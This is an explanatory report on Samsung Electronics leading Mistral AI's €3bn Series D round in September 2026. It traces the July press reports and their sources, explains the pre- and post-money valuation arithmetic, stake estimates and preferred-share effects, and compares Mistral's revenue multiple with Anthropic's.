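# Samsung's investment in Mistral: the July 2026 talks, the €20bn valuation and the September deal

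## The two companies, the July report and the September deal

The *Financial Times* reported on 22 July 2026 that Samsung was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of euros, perhaps €1bn, in the French AI developer Mistral at a valuation of roughly €20bn. The newspaper cited sources rather than either company, and Reuters' *Samsung in talks to invest in Mistral at 20 billion euro valuation*, published the same day, included no confirmation. The talks led to a deal, and on 8 September Mistral announced that it had raised €3bn at a valuation of more than €21bn, with Samsung Electronics as the lead investor. Neither company disclosed how much Samsung invested.

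### Mistral

Three French researchers founded Mistral in 2023 and based it in Paris. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, had spent nearly three years at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to École Polytechnique (2023), the engineering school where he and Guillaume Lample had both studied. Lample and the third founder, Timothée Lacroix, came from Meta, the owner of Facebook. Fortune (2025) dates the company's founding to April, while École Polytechnique dates it to February.

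Mistral develops large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code. A model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the output is useful. Mistral is best known for open-weight models, whose weights it publishes. A customer can download them, install the model on its own servers or in a cloud of its choice, and adjust it to its own work, according to *삼성, ‘유럽의 오픈AI’에 베팅…미스트랄 4.7조 투자판 주도* (권, 2026), on the Korean news site iNews24. With a closed model, the customer sends its questions to machines that the developer or a partner controls, and the developer can change or withdraw the model.

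A developer can release a model's weights but keep its training data private. Apertus, a Swiss project, offers its training data as well as its weights, as Mealha (2026) points out in *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round*. Mistral does not release the weights of all its models. Orrick (2026), the law firm that advises the company, describes its range as a mixture of open-source and proprietary models.

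Mistral gives away some of its models, so it has to charge for other things. Its website menu includes Studio, for building and running AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps); Forge, for training a customer's own models; Vibe, an agent for long tasks, with a version for programmers; and a cloud service that rents out computing power. The cloud service needs buildings and chips, and Mealha reports that Mistral is already spending €4bn on data centres in France and elsewhere in Europe, with one site running outside Paris and another under construction in Sweden.

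Mistral's customers are mainly large organisations. *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, the company's announcement of the September deal, reports more than 125 enterprise customers, including Airbus, the bank HSBC and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, and operations in 20 countries. Mistral also supplies the French military, according to Reuters. Johan Bergqvist, the chief financial officer, told Landauro and Howcroft that Mistral was on track for $1bn of annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026 (*French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*). Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of the subscriptions and contracts in force on a given date, so it can be much higher than a fast-growing company's actual revenue over the past twelve months.

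### Samsung Electronics

Samsung Electronics, the South Korean company that bought the shares, makes phones, televisions, home appliances, network equipment and chips. Its third-quarter report, which 박 (2026) summarised in November in *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*, shows sales of 500.6 trillion won for January to September 2026, or about €320bn at the exchange rate Korean reporters used for the Mistral deal. The chip division brought in 71% of that. Phones no longer determine the company's results, though Samsung still sold 22% of the world's smartphones in the third quarter.

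The chip division's business is nearly all memory. Memory chips hold the data a processor is working on, and AI data centres need a great deal of them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside an AI processor to feed it data quickly, is particularly important for AI. Samsung's memory sales for the nine months were 336 trillion won, compared with 104 trillion in all of 2025. Much of the increase came from higher prices. The average selling price of its memory was about 270% above the 2025 average, or nearly four times as high. Samsung had 38.3% of the market by value for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers and servers.

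The remaining 20 trillion won or so of chip sales comes from the processors Samsung designs itself and from its foundry business, which makes chips to other firms' designs. Tesla, for example, has a foundry contract with Samsung worth about $16.5bn that runs to 2033. The foundry business is small compared with memory, but an AI developer can be a customer of both, buying memory for its data centres now and having Samsung manufacture its own chip if it ever wants one.

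### Mistral's five funding rounds

Mistral is not listed on a stock exchange. It raises money from investors through funding rounds. Over a few weeks or months, it agrees a price with a group of investors and sells them new shares. These shares are equity, or part-ownership of the company. Unlike a loan, the money never has to be repaid, but the existing owners end up with a smaller percentage of the company. The first sizeable round is usually called the seed round and later rounds are lettered, so a Series D is normally the fourth round after the seed.

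A funding round usually has a lead investor, which negotiates the main terms, especially the price, and tends to put in one of the largest sums. The other investors then decide whether to join on those terms. ASML led Mistral's Series C in September 2025, investing €1.3bn of the €1.7bn raised (ASML, 2025). It received about 11% of Mistral and a seat on the company's Strategic Committee, an advisory role that went to ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen.

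| Round | Date | Sum raised | Led by | Valuation, new money included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | June 2023 | €105m | Lightspeed | €240m |
| Series A | December 2023 | €385m | Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) | €2bn |
| Series B | June 2024 | €600m | General Catalyst and DST Global | €5.8bn |
| Series C | September 2025 | €1.7bn | ASML | €11.7bn |
| Series D | September 2026 | €3bn | Samsung Electronics, with Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG Equity as co-leads | more than €21bn |

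Mistral's early funding figures reflected investors' hopes more than its business. Lightspeed's *Building With Mistral* (2023) announced the seed round in June 2023. At the time, Mistral had no product and its first few employees had started work only days before, according to The Irish Times' *Four-week-old AI start-up raises record €105m in European push* (2023). Six months later the company was valued at €2bn, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises General Catalyst on Mistral AI’s €385 Million Series A Funding* (2023).

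Coverager's *Mistral AI raises €600 million* splits the Series B into €468m of shares and €132m of debt. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z on Mistral AI’s €595 Million Series* (2024) puts the total at €595m, while Orrick, which acted for the other side, puts it at €600m. The Series D was larger than the first four rounds combined, which brought in about €2.8bn including the Series B debt.

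Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies in the hope of selling them at a profit, led the first three rounds, but a manufacturer led each of the last two. Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) still lists Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed among the Series C participants, and all three invested again in 2026.

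### The terms of the Series D

Mistral AI describes a €3bn round at a post-money valuation of more than €21bn, which includes the new €3bn. It names Samsung Electronics as the lead and the Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG Equity as co-leads. Landauro and Howcroft reported for Reuters that all three led the round jointly. In its own statement, Samsung says it led the round and does not mention the other two.

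PSG Equity is an investment firm that had backed Mistral since the Series C. The European Commission set up the newer Scaleup Europe Fund, with about €5bn, so that Europe's largest technology companies would not have to look abroad for capital, and in May 2026 chose the Swedish investment firm EQT to manage it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation in Europe's largest tech equity*). The fund had already appeared in the July report as a possible participant.

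Twenty other investors joined the leads. Three are new: the private equity firm Advent, funds and accounts run by the American asset manager BlackRock, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. The other seventeen already held stakes. They include ASML, the chip designer Nvidia, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the bank BNP Paribas, the venture arm of the American software company Salesforce, and the venture firms from the earlier rounds. Microsoft, which had agreed in July to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure, did not take part.

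SiliconANGLE's *French open-source AI model startup Mistral AI raises $640M at $6B valuation* (2024) names Samsung Venture Investment Corporation, the group's venture capital arm, among the backers of Mistral's Series B. Coverager does too, and Telecompaper's *Samsung eyes EUR 1 bln investment in French generative AI company Mistral* mentioned that investment when the talks came to light. Landauro and Howcroft write for Reuters that Samsung invested in Mistral for the first time in September. Both can be true if they meant Samsung Electronics buying in its own name. The venture arm's holding was probably small, because it was one of more than twenty investors in a €600m round, but it means that someone in the Samsung group had been following Mistral's finances for two years before the talks.

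There is little public information on how much Samsung invested. Samsung (2026) describes "a strategic equity stake to support long-term technology collaboration" but gives no figure. MLex's *Samsung invests in Mistral AI, adopts its AI systems for chipmaking* (2026) notes the omission, and 권 warns that the €3bn is the size of the whole round and that Samsung's payment and percentage are both undisclosed. ASML's share of the Series C, about three-quarters, is a poor guide to Samsung's share of this round, since Samsung had two co-leads and there were more other investors. Samsung's finances do not narrow the range either, because the full €3bn would have been less than 2% of its operating profit for the first nine months of 2026.

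### The record

Mistral calls the Series D "the largest equity fundraising round ever completed by a European technology company". Landauro and Howcroft report that Mistral made a narrower claim, that it was the biggest equity round by a *privately owned* European technology firm. 권 also limits the record to unlisted companies.

The extra words matter because listed companies raise equity too. They sell new shares when they first list and sometimes again years later, and established firms can raise very large amounts this way. Read literally, Mistral's sentence ranks its round above all of those sales. The Reuters version compares it only with rounds by other unlisted companies, which is the usual comparison for a lettered round and probably what Mistral meant by "fundraising round". Mistral's announcement lists no earlier deals for comparison, so the narrower wording is safer to repeat.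 Both versions cover only equity, not borrowing, which pays for a good part of the data centres that AI companies build.

### What the money is for

The announcement lists research first among the uses of the money, followed by infrastructure, sales and growth abroad. The round is meant to "significantly expand Mistral's frontier research", meaning work on models close to the best yet built, and to pay for more computing capacity to train them. Bergqvist gave Reuters much the same order. Mensch put more emphasis on infrastructure. He said the funding would go towards data centres and computing capacity that Mistral can both use and rent to others, and that in the long run he wants the company "to fully rely on capacity that we are building ourselves". Mealha concludes that much of the money is going into construction rather than software.

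These accounts are compatible, since training a large model mostly requires computing capacity, and the same data centre can train Mistral's models one month and serve a paying customer the next. But Mistral has not published a split between these uses, and the €4bn data-centre programme alone is bigger than the round. Mistral had raised further debt for the programme in March.

### From April to September

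Samsung and Mistral were in contact well before the *Financial Times* reported it. On 2 April 2026 Mensch and other Mistral executives visited Samsung's chip campus at Hwaseong, south of Seoul, and met Jun Young-hyun, the head of the chip division, according to 권. They reportedly discussed the supply of memory for AI, the wider chip supply chain and technical cooperation. The next day Mensch spoke with Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, at a lunch in Seoul for the visiting French president, Emmanuel Macron.

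Samsung and Mistral signed the investment agreement in a similar setting, at the Élysée Palace in Paris on 8 September, after a summit between Macron and the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, as Choi (2026) reported that day in *Samsung Electronics-Mistral AI Investment Agreement Signed on Occasion of Lee-Macron Summit*. The agreement also commits Mistral to help develop an in-house AI model for Samsung's exclusive use. The two companies had been discussing cooperation for more than three months when the July report appeared, though the accounts of the April meetings mention chips and technology, not shares.

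## What a report of investment talks establishes

In a report of investment talks, a journalist writes that a company and an investor are negotiating, usually citing anonymous people close to the negotiation. If the story is accurate, the two sides were discussing roughly the reported terms at the time. They may still fail to agree, and either can normally withdraw at this stage.

Talks that go well tend to produce a term sheet, a document of a few pages with the price, the amount and the new investor's main rights. By signing it, the two sides usually promise to keep the terms confidential, and the company often agrees not to look for a better offer for a few weeks. The investor doesn't commit to buying until it signs the full investment agreement. The round closes when the investors pay and the company issues the shares, either on the day the agreement is signed or later, for example if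 a regulator has to approve the purchase first. The company can announce the deal before or after closing, and by doing so it vouches for the figures it chooses to publish.

Samsung and Mistral had reached the investment agreement by 8 September, according to Han (2026) in *Samsung Leads 4.7 Trillion Won Investment in French AI Firm Mistral*. In July, the talks were continuing and the terms were not final, according to 张 in *三星洽谈投资法国AI独角兽Mistral，公司估值将升至200亿欧元*, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn's summary of the *Financial Times* story. None of the July accounts mentions a term sheet, so the companies may or may not have had one by then.

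### The chain of sources

Bloomberg published the first report, on the round as a whole, on 12 June. People familiar with the matter said Mistral was in talks to raise about €3bn at a valuation of about €20bn. The talks were at an early stage and both figures could change, according to *Mistral in talks to raise at €20bn valuation, reports say* (Leprince-Ringuet, 2026), published the same day by Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups. TNW's *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation* adds that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the valuation might go higher if enough investors wanted to take part.

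Bloomberg named none of those investors. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral reportedly seeking $3.5B funding round amid physics AI push* (2026) suggested ASML only because existing backers often join late rounds, though ASML did join this one.

Sifted's reporters then broke the news that the Swedish firm EQT was in talks to lead or co-lead the round through the Scaleup Europe Fund, as they recalled a week later in the podcast episode *Inside Mistral’s monster fundraise and Palantir-like repositioning*. They had three sources with direct knowledge of the matter, according to Vestbee's *The €5B Scaleup Europe Fund* (2026).

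The *Financial Times* first named Samsung as a potential investor on 22 July. Reuters repeated the story within hours but said it "could not immediately verify the report". News agencies use this phrase when they have not found their own source by the time they publish, and it does not mean that they doubt the story. Leprince-Ringuet (2026), in Sifted's *Samsung in talks to back Mistral’s Series D, say reports*, wrote that a source with direct knowledge had confirmed that Samsung was in talks to back the round. That source confirmed only the talks, and Leprince-Ringuet relied on other outlets' reporting for the sum and the valuation.

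Two newsrooms, the *Financial Times* and Sifted, had their own sources on Samsung. The rest of the coverage repeated the *Financial Times*, including German-language coverage such as APA's *FT* (2026), a short item from the Austrian national news agency that credits the newspaper for both the sum and the valuation. Someone who saw the story on eight websites that day was probably reading one newsroom's reporting, or two newsrooms' if Sifted was among them. Those two reports may not be fully independent either, because neither newsroom identified its sources and the same person could have spoken to both.

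### How much Samsung might invest

The accounts disagree most visibly about the size of Samsung's investment. According to TNW's *Samsung reportedly in talks to back Mistral at €20bn valuation*, the *Financial Times* put it at "hundreds of millions of euros" and several summaries then rounded this up to about €1bn.

The *Financial Times* probably gave both a range and its upper end, and TNW repeated only the range. Reuters attributes both figures to the newspaper, saying that Samsung was in talks to invest hundreds of millions and that it could invest about €1bn. 张 also gives both, with €1bn as the most Samsung might put in. Leprince-Ringuet, APA and The Decoder's *Samsung deepens its AI empire with a potential billion-euro stake* also say "up to" €1bn. So many writers are unlikely to have made the same rounding error and then all credited it to the *Financial Times*. TNW's article has at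 least one other slip in its figures, since it puts Mistral's borrowing earlier in the year at €830m where 张 and Leprince-Ringuet have $830m.

TNW was right, though, that the figure became more definite as other outlets repeated it. An investment of €300m would fit "up to €1bn" but not Reuters' "about €1bn", and Telecompaper dropped even the "about". The German headline of *Scale-up-Finanzierung* (2026) has Samsung considering a "Milliardeninvestment", an investment in the billions. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *Samsung's Mistral Talks Could Give Europe's AI Push a Powerful Chip Backer* described "advanced talks", which the other summaries of the same story did not. The talks may well have been advanced, since the two companies had a deal seven weeks later, but a reader in July had no good reason to think so, when Leprince-Ringuet was warning that the terms could still change.

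### The size of the round

Nearly every account that gives a size for the round puts it at €3bn, the figure Bloomberg had published in June, but 张 puts it at more than €5bn. The *Financial Times* itself seems to have been less specific, because Entrepreneur Asia Pacific quotes it as saying that Mistral wanted several billion euros.

张 does not explain the higher number. It may be a mix-up with the €5bn target of the Scaleup Europe Fund, which appears in the same story, or it may have started as a running total. Mistral's first four rounds raised about €2.8bn, so a fifth round of €3bn would bring the total to €5.8bn. The figure was an outlier on the day, and the September announcement showed that it was wrong.

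### Who declined to comment

Reuters published at least two versions of its story on 22 July. In the earlier one, Parashuraman wrote that neither Samsung nor Mistral had immediately responded. In the later one, Mistral had declined to comment and Samsung still had not replied. Mistral also declined to comment to Sifted, and Samsung did not reply. APA could not reach either company. 张 reports that Samsung, Mistral and EQT all declined to comment, presumably when the *Financial Times* asked. TNW writes that both Samsung and Mistral declined to comment when Reuters contacted them, which matches neither version of the Reuters story.

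Accounts of Samsung's response differ mostly because of who asked and when. Samsung seems to have declined to comment to the *Financial Times*, which would have approached it before publication, and then not to have answered the outlets that called afterwards. TNW probably credited Reuters with the newspaper's line that Samsung had declined to comment.

None of these responses is much evidence of whether the story was true. A company in negotiations has good reasons to keep quiet, and many companies have a policy of not commenting on rumours, true or false. A flat denial would have been informative, but no outlet reported one.

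### Whether Samsung was already an investor

APA reported in its headline that Samsung was considering an "Einstieg", the German word for a first entry into a company. Other summaries of the *Financial Times* story, including 张's and The Decoder's, mention the venture arm's earlier stake.

MergerLinks (2024), a database of deals, lists Samsung's venture arm, Samsung Venture Investment, among the Series B investors but not Samsung Electronics, so Reuters could fairly call Samsung Electronics a first-time investor in September. News stories often call either company "Samsung". In 2024, the Asia Business Daily's *'European OpenAI' Raises 900 Billion Won... Samsung and Nvidia Also Invest* used "Samsung" in the headline and "Samsung Venture Investment" in the text.

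APA's "Einstieg" ("entry") is correct only if "Samsung" means the electronics company, because Samsung's venture arm had already bought shares in Mistral in 2024. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) does not list the venture arm among the Series D investors, so it did not buy more shares in September. It may still own its 2024 shares, since a list of participants in a new round leaves out existing shareholders who did not take part.

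### The reports against the outcome

| What the reports had | Where it came from | What happened | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral is raising about €3bn | Bloomberg, 12 June | €3bn | Confirmed |
| Valuation of about €20bn | Bloomberg, 12 June | More than €21bn | Close |
| Scaleup Europe Fund may lead or co-lead | Sifted, before 22 July | It co-led | Confirmed |
| Samsung is in talks to invest | *Financial Times*, 22 July; Sifted's own source | It invested | Confirmed |
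| Samsung may invest hundreds of millions, up to €1bn | *Financial Times*, 22 July | Samsung published no figure | Unknown |
| Samsung's venture arm already had a stake | *Financial Times*, 22 July | MergerLinks lists it in the 2024 round | Confirmed |
| The round exceeds €5bn | 张, 22 July | €3bn | Wrong |
| Mistral could be the Scaleup Europe Fund's first investment | Vestbee, 23 July | It was the third | Wrong |

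The valuation counts as close rather than confirmed partly because most of the reports did not specify what the €20bn included. 张 took it as the value including the new money. On that reading, the final figure, which Orrick also gives as post-money, was at least 5% higher. If Bloomberg's sources instead meant the value before the new money, the comparable final figure is a little over €18bn, up to 10% lower. The first reading is more likely, since the same reports gave the €20bn alongside the Series C valuation of €11.7bn, which was post-money.

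Vestbee's hedged suggestion about the fund's first investment was reasonable in July. Two weeks later, EQT (2026) announced that the fund's first deal was with ICEYE, a Finnish radar satellite operator. According to EQT Ventures, the fund had made one more investment by the time it invested in Mistral.

The table makes the July reports look more complete than they were, because it leaves out what they missed. None of them had Samsung leading the round. Readers would have expected EQT's fund to lead it, with Samsung as a large participant. The reports also didn't mention BlackRock, Advent, Luxembourg or PSG Equity, the other co-lead. They missed the commercial part of the deal too, in which Samsung will use Mistral's models to find defects and tune equipment in its chip factories. Several outlets guessed at a link with Samsung's business, but they had in mind Samsung supplying memory to Mistral.

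### What one correct report shows about others

The July story is good evidence that the *Financial Times* had sources who knew about the negotiation, mainly because it named Samsung. Bloomberg had published the valuation almost six weeks earlier but named no investors, and an outsider guessing at the next large backer of a French AI company would have had many candidates. The valuation is much weaker evidence, since anyone could have repeated it from Bloomberg's report.

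This one case is weak evidence of how often reports of talks lead to deals. Even if only half of them did, a report picked at random would have an even chance of being followed by a deal, as this one was.

The *Financial Times* also reported on Mistral's previous round before it closed, and that story would have been a poor forecast of the final deal. On 1 August 2025 the newspaper reported that Mistral was in talks with venture capital firms and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, to raise $1bn at a valuation of $10bn, according to Reuters' *Mistral in talks with VC firms, MGX to raise funds* (2025). Less than six weeks later, Mistral announced that it had raised €1.7bn (about $2bn) at a valuation close to $14bn. ASML provided most of the money, and MGX is not among the participants that Caisse des Dépôts lists.

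The August 2025 story could still be true, since Mistral may well have talked to MGX and then preferred ASML's offer. A report of talks describes a negotiation, so it can be accurate even if the negotiation fails. For the same reason, a completed deal does not prove every detail of the earlier report.

In 2025, reports closer to the announcement were more accurate. Bloomberg reported €2bn at a €12bn valuation, and two sources gave Sifted a valuation of €11.6bn, within 1% of the final figure. Reuters reported ASML's involvement on a Sunday, and the companies confirmed it two days later (Reuters, *Europe’s most valuable AI startup secures €1.7bn with ASML as lead investor*, 2025). In the 2026 round, some early reports were also right. Bloomberg got the size right 88 days before the announcement. The *Financial Times* named Samsung 48 days before, earlier relative to the announcement than its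 MGX story in the previous round. Timing probably matters less than how settled the terms already are, which outsiders can rarely tell.

In all three rounds, the final valuation was higher than first reported. In 2024, Mistral was initially reported to be seeking a valuation of about $5bn and got $6bn, according to SiliconANGLE. The gap was about 20% that year, nearly 40% in 2025 and, if the €20bn was a post-money figure, about 5% in 2026. Investors were bidding up AI companies throughout this period, so the pattern might not hold in a falling market. The leaks may also have raised the final valuations, because other investors could learn from a published price that a round was open and roughly what they would have to offer.

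All three rounds ended in a deal, so they are limited evidence of how reliable reports of talks are. Companies seldom announce that talks have failed, and the original story gets no follow-up. Measuring reliability would require collecting every report of talks that a newspaper published over several years, including talks that produced no deal, and checking each report against what followed.

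## What a valuation of €20bn means

Mistral's €21bn valuation is the price of one new Series D share multiplied by the total number of shares. The Series D investors bought about a seventh of the company, and nobody offered to buy all of it for €21bn. The valuation is therefore only a rough guide to what the whole company is worth.

### Pre-money and post-money

A pre-money valuation is the price that the company and its new investors agree for the business before their cash arrives. A post-money valuation includes the cash, since a company with an extra €3bn in the bank should be worth €3bn more. Two formulas connect the figures:

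- Post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money
- New investors' share = new money ÷ post-money valuation

Suppose a company with 18 million shares agrees with investors on a price of €1,000 a share. Its pre-money valuation is then €18bn. It sells 3 million new shares for €3bn, which brings the total to 21 million shares and the post-money valuation to €21bn. The new investors own 14.3% of the company. The share count and price are invented, but the valuations and the €3bn raised are those of the Series D.

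Dividing €3bn by €18bn gives 16.7%, which overstates the investors' stake because the €18bn excludes the new shares.

The 14.3% is an upper limit. *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z* (2026), by the two investors' law firm, Latham & Watkins, gives the post-money valuation as €21bn, while Mistral AI says "more than €21 billion". At €21.5bn, the new shares would make up 14.0% of the company. Percentages like these normally count shares promised to employees as well as those already issued, which investors call the fully diluted total.

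### What €1bn would have bought

The €20bn valuation in the July reports was probably post-money, but most of the reports didn't specify this, and Samsung's percentage stake would have depended on whether it was.

| Valuation | €300m buys | €1bn buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €20bn post-money | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| €20bn pre-money, with €3bn raised | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| €21bn post-money, as in September | 1.4% | 4.8% |

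TechNews' *繼微軟後三星也來了！擬砸 10 億歐元投資 Mistral，估值衝破 200 億歐元* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the *Financial Times* story, describes Samsung's money as helping Mistral reach a valuation of about €20bn. This wording fits a post-money figure better, because a pre-money valuation excludes new investment. It is only slight evidence, since a journalist summarising another newspaper's story may not have had the distinction in mind.

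The sources may not have had a precise answer. While a round is open, the post-money valuation changes with the amount raised, even if the price per share stays the same. With a pre-money valuation of €18bn, raising €2bn gives €20bn and raising €3bn gives €21bn. The increase from about €20bn in July to more than €21bn in September could therefore reflect a higher price, a larger round or rounding.

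Samsung's possible stake depended much more on how much it invested than on whether the €20bn was a pre-money or post-money valuation. Switching between the two changes the stake that €1bn buys by less than one percentage point. The *Financial Times* range of hundreds of millions up to €1bn could mean a stake of anywhere from about 1% to 5%.

### How much earlier shareholders gained

Mistral's valuation nearly doubled, from €11.7bn in September 2025 to €21bn a year later. The price of the earlier investors' shares rose less sharply, because €3bn of the €9.3bn increase was cash that the new investors had just paid in.

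To find the gain on an existing share, compare the new pre-money valuation with the previous post-money one, because both cover the same set of shares. For the Series D, €18bn divided by €11.7bn is 1.5, so a share bought in the Series C had gained about 54%. The same calculation for each of Mistral's rounds gives:

| Round | Valuation compared with the previous round | Price per share compared with the previous round |
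| --- | --- | --- |
| Series A, December 2023 | 8.3 times | 6.7 times |
| Series B, June 2024 | 2.9 times | 2.7 times |
| Series C, September 2025 | 2.0 times | 1.7 times |
| Series D, September 2026 | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |

The right-hand column is approximate. It counts the €468m of shares in the Series B but not the debt, and it assumes that Mistral issued no other shares between rounds. If Mistral gave new shares to employees, the true gains were a little smaller.

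Mistral's valuation is now about 88 times what it was at the seed round, but a share bought in that round is worth about 48 times its original price, because Mistral has since sold new shares. Each sale also reduced the percentage that early investors held, which is called dilution. An investor who owned 10% after the seed round and never bought or sold a share would now own about 5.4%.

### ASML's stake

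ASML invested €1.3bn in Mistral's Series C at a post-money valuation of €11.7bn. Dividing the investment by the valuation gives a stake of 11.1%, which matches the figure of about 11% that ASML announced.

The Series D reduced the existing shares from the whole company to 18/21 of it, or 85.7%. If ASML had bought no new shares, its stake would have fallen from 11.1% to 9.5%. But the stake would have been worth €2.0bn both before the round, when the company was worth €18bn, and after it, when the company was worth €21bn. That is €700m more than ASML paid.

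ASML took part in the Series D, so it probably owns more than 9.5%. To stay at 11.1%, it would have had to buy 11.1% of the new shares, for about €333m. Investors often negotiate the right to do this, known as a pro rata right. Mistral did not disclose in its announcement how much ASML invested this time, so ASML's stake is most likely between 9.5% and a little over 11%.

Samsung could have led the Series D and still own much less of Mistral than ASML does. To match even a 9.5% stake, it would have had to invest €2bn of the €3bn round, leaving €1bn for the other 22 investors, including two co-leads.

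### Samsung's stake

Neither company disclosed Samsung's percentage in September. The upper limit is just under 14.3%, and Samsung would have come close to it only by paying for nearly the whole round. The most useful guide is still the July range of €500m to €1bn, which would have bought about 2.4% to 4.8%. Samsung could have invested more than €1bn, since that figure dates from before anyone reported that it would lead the round. An investment of €1.5bn, half the round, would have bought 7.1%.

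The Samsung group may own slightly more of Mistral than Samsung Electronics bought in September, because the group's venture arm invested in the Series B. The amount is not public, but every €10m invested in 2024 bought about 0.17% of Mistral. Two later rounds would have diluted that to about 0.13%, worth around €26m at the September price. Even €50m would add only about 0.6 percentage points to the group's total.

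The exact figure is most likely to appear in Samsung's regular financial reports. Listed South Korean companies publish lists of their shareholdings in other companies, usually with the percentage owned and the value in the accounts. Samsung filed its third-quarter report, the first to cover September, on 16 November, according to 이 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 시설투자 57조…93% 반도체에 집행*, an article about the report's capital spending figures. The London stock exchange notice, Samsung's *2026 3Q Interim Business Report* (2026), only links to the full document. If Samsung paid for the shares after 30 September, they would belong in the fourth-quarter accounts and would first appear in the annual report, due by the end of March 2027.

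The Series D valued Mistral at 33 trillion won. Samsung's dividend for the third quarter was nearly as much, at 30 trillion won, according to Nam (2026) in *Samsung Electronics' Q3 dividend jumps 12-fold, investors remain disappointed*.

### Why the valuation is not a market price

Trading among many buyers and sellers sets the price of a listed company's shares, and the price changes as news arrives. Anyone who thinks the price is too high can sell, and some investors can profit from a fall by borrowing shares and selling them.

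Mistral and the lead investors set the price in one negotiation. Investors who thought €18bn was too much for the existing business stayed out, so their opinion had no effect on the published figure. The price also stays the same until the next round, even if the business does much better or worse in the meantime.

Some of the buyers had reasons to accept a high price. Samsung signed a technology partnership with Mistral alongside the investment, so it may have been willing to pay more than the shares alone were worth. With its profits, it could also overpay without much harm. Of the 23 investors, 18 already owned Mistral shares. A higher price raises the reported value of those shares, although it also makes the new ones more expensive.

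But PSG Equity, Advent and the BlackRock funds had no such partnership to gain from. They are financial investors, which make money only if the shares rise in value. Investors in the same round normally pay the same price per share, so these firms probably paid what Samsung paid. Their participation is fairly good evidence that the price was not just a favour from a business partner.

Landauro and Howcroft report that the round made Mistral Europe's second-highest-valued private technology group. Rankings like this compare prices that different investors agreed at different times, perhaps for shares with different rights. They are good enough to tell a €20bn company from a €2bn one, but unreliable when valuations are close.

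### Preferred shares

A valuation also treats all of a company's shares as equally valuable, though they often are not. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that the ordinary shares of founders and employees lack. The most common is a liquidation preference, which means that if the company is sold or closes down, these investors get their original investment back before ordinary shareholders receive anything.

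Suppose the Series D investors have a standard preference and another company later buys Mistral for €10bn. With equal shares, their 14.3% would bring them €1.4bn. With the preference, they can take back their €3bn instead, and the other shareholders divide €7bn rather than €8.6bn. If the buyer pays €30bn, the Series D investors do better by giving up the preference and taking 14.3% of the price, or €4.3bn. The preference therefore matters only if Mistral sells for less than €21bn. (The example ignores any preferences from earlier rounds.)

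The new shares in effect come with insurance against a fall in Mistral's value, and the investors paid partly for that insurance. Multiplying the price of these shares by the total number of shares therefore overstates the company's value.

Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev, finance researchers at the University of British Columbia and Stanford, estimated the size of this effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They studied 135 American unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1bn, and took the rights of each type of share from the companies' legal filings. They modelled how each company's value might change and how its shareholders would divide the money if it was sold, listed on the stock market or failed. They then calculated what the whole company would have to be worth for the price the latest investors paid to be fair.

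The reported valuations were on average 48% higher than these estimates, and for 14 companies they were more than twice as high. Of the 135 companies, 65 were worth less than $1bn by those estimates and so were not unicorns. The latest price overstated the value of ordinary shares, which had none of the special protections, by 56% on average.

Many of the companies had granted their newest investors more than a standard preference. In 30% of them these investors ranked ahead of all other shareholders, in 24% they could block a listing at a low price, and in 15% they had a guaranteed minimum return in a listing. In 2014, for example, the payments company Square sold shares at $15.46 each and guaranteed the buyers $18.56 if it went public. It listed a year later at $9 a share and had to give those investors about $93m of extra shares, at the expense of its other shareholders.

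The investors may have paid a fair price for shares with good protection, and the study does not imply that they overpaid. The error comes from applying that price to shares without that protection.

If Mistral's valuation were too high by the average of 48%, the company would be worth about €14bn. But the average is a poor guide to any one company, because the result depends heavily on the terms of the shares. The companies studied were also American and raised money years before the AI boom. A company with many interested investors can refuse to grant unusual protections. Neither Mistral's announcement nor Latham & Watkins' describes the rights attached to the new shares. French companies must publicly file their articles of association, which should set out the rights of any preferred shares, though investors can put other terms in a private shareholders' agreement.

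### The price compared with revenue

Investors often judge the price of a fast-growing company by its revenue multiple, the valuation divided by annual revenue. This ratio lets them compare companies of different sizes, including ones that do not yet make a profit.

Landauro and Howcroft convert Mistral's €21bn valuation to about $24bn, which is about 24 times the target of $1bn in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026. The valuation dates from September, when revenue was presumably lower and the multiple therefore higher. If annual recurring revenue was then $600m, for example, the multiple was about 40.

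Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, is a useful comparison, partly because Samsung also bought shares in it, in the Series H round of May 2026 (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 미스트랄 4.7조 투자 주도…'AI 동맹' 확대*). Landauro and Howcroft give Anthropic's valuation as $965bn in September, which probably comes from that round.

Anthropic's revenue for July to September was $17bn, according to a securities filing cited in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That was about 47% more than in the second quarter, when revenue had grown by about 144%. These growth rates imply revenue of roughly $11.6bn for April to June and $4.7bn for January to March. Multiplying each quarter's revenue by four gives an annual rate to compare with the valuation.

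| Company and period | Annual rate of revenue | Valuation as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, target for the end of December 2026 | $1bn | 24 |
| Anthropic, January to March 2026 | about $19bn | 51 |
| Anthropic, April to June 2026 | about $46bn | 21 |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $68bn | 14 |

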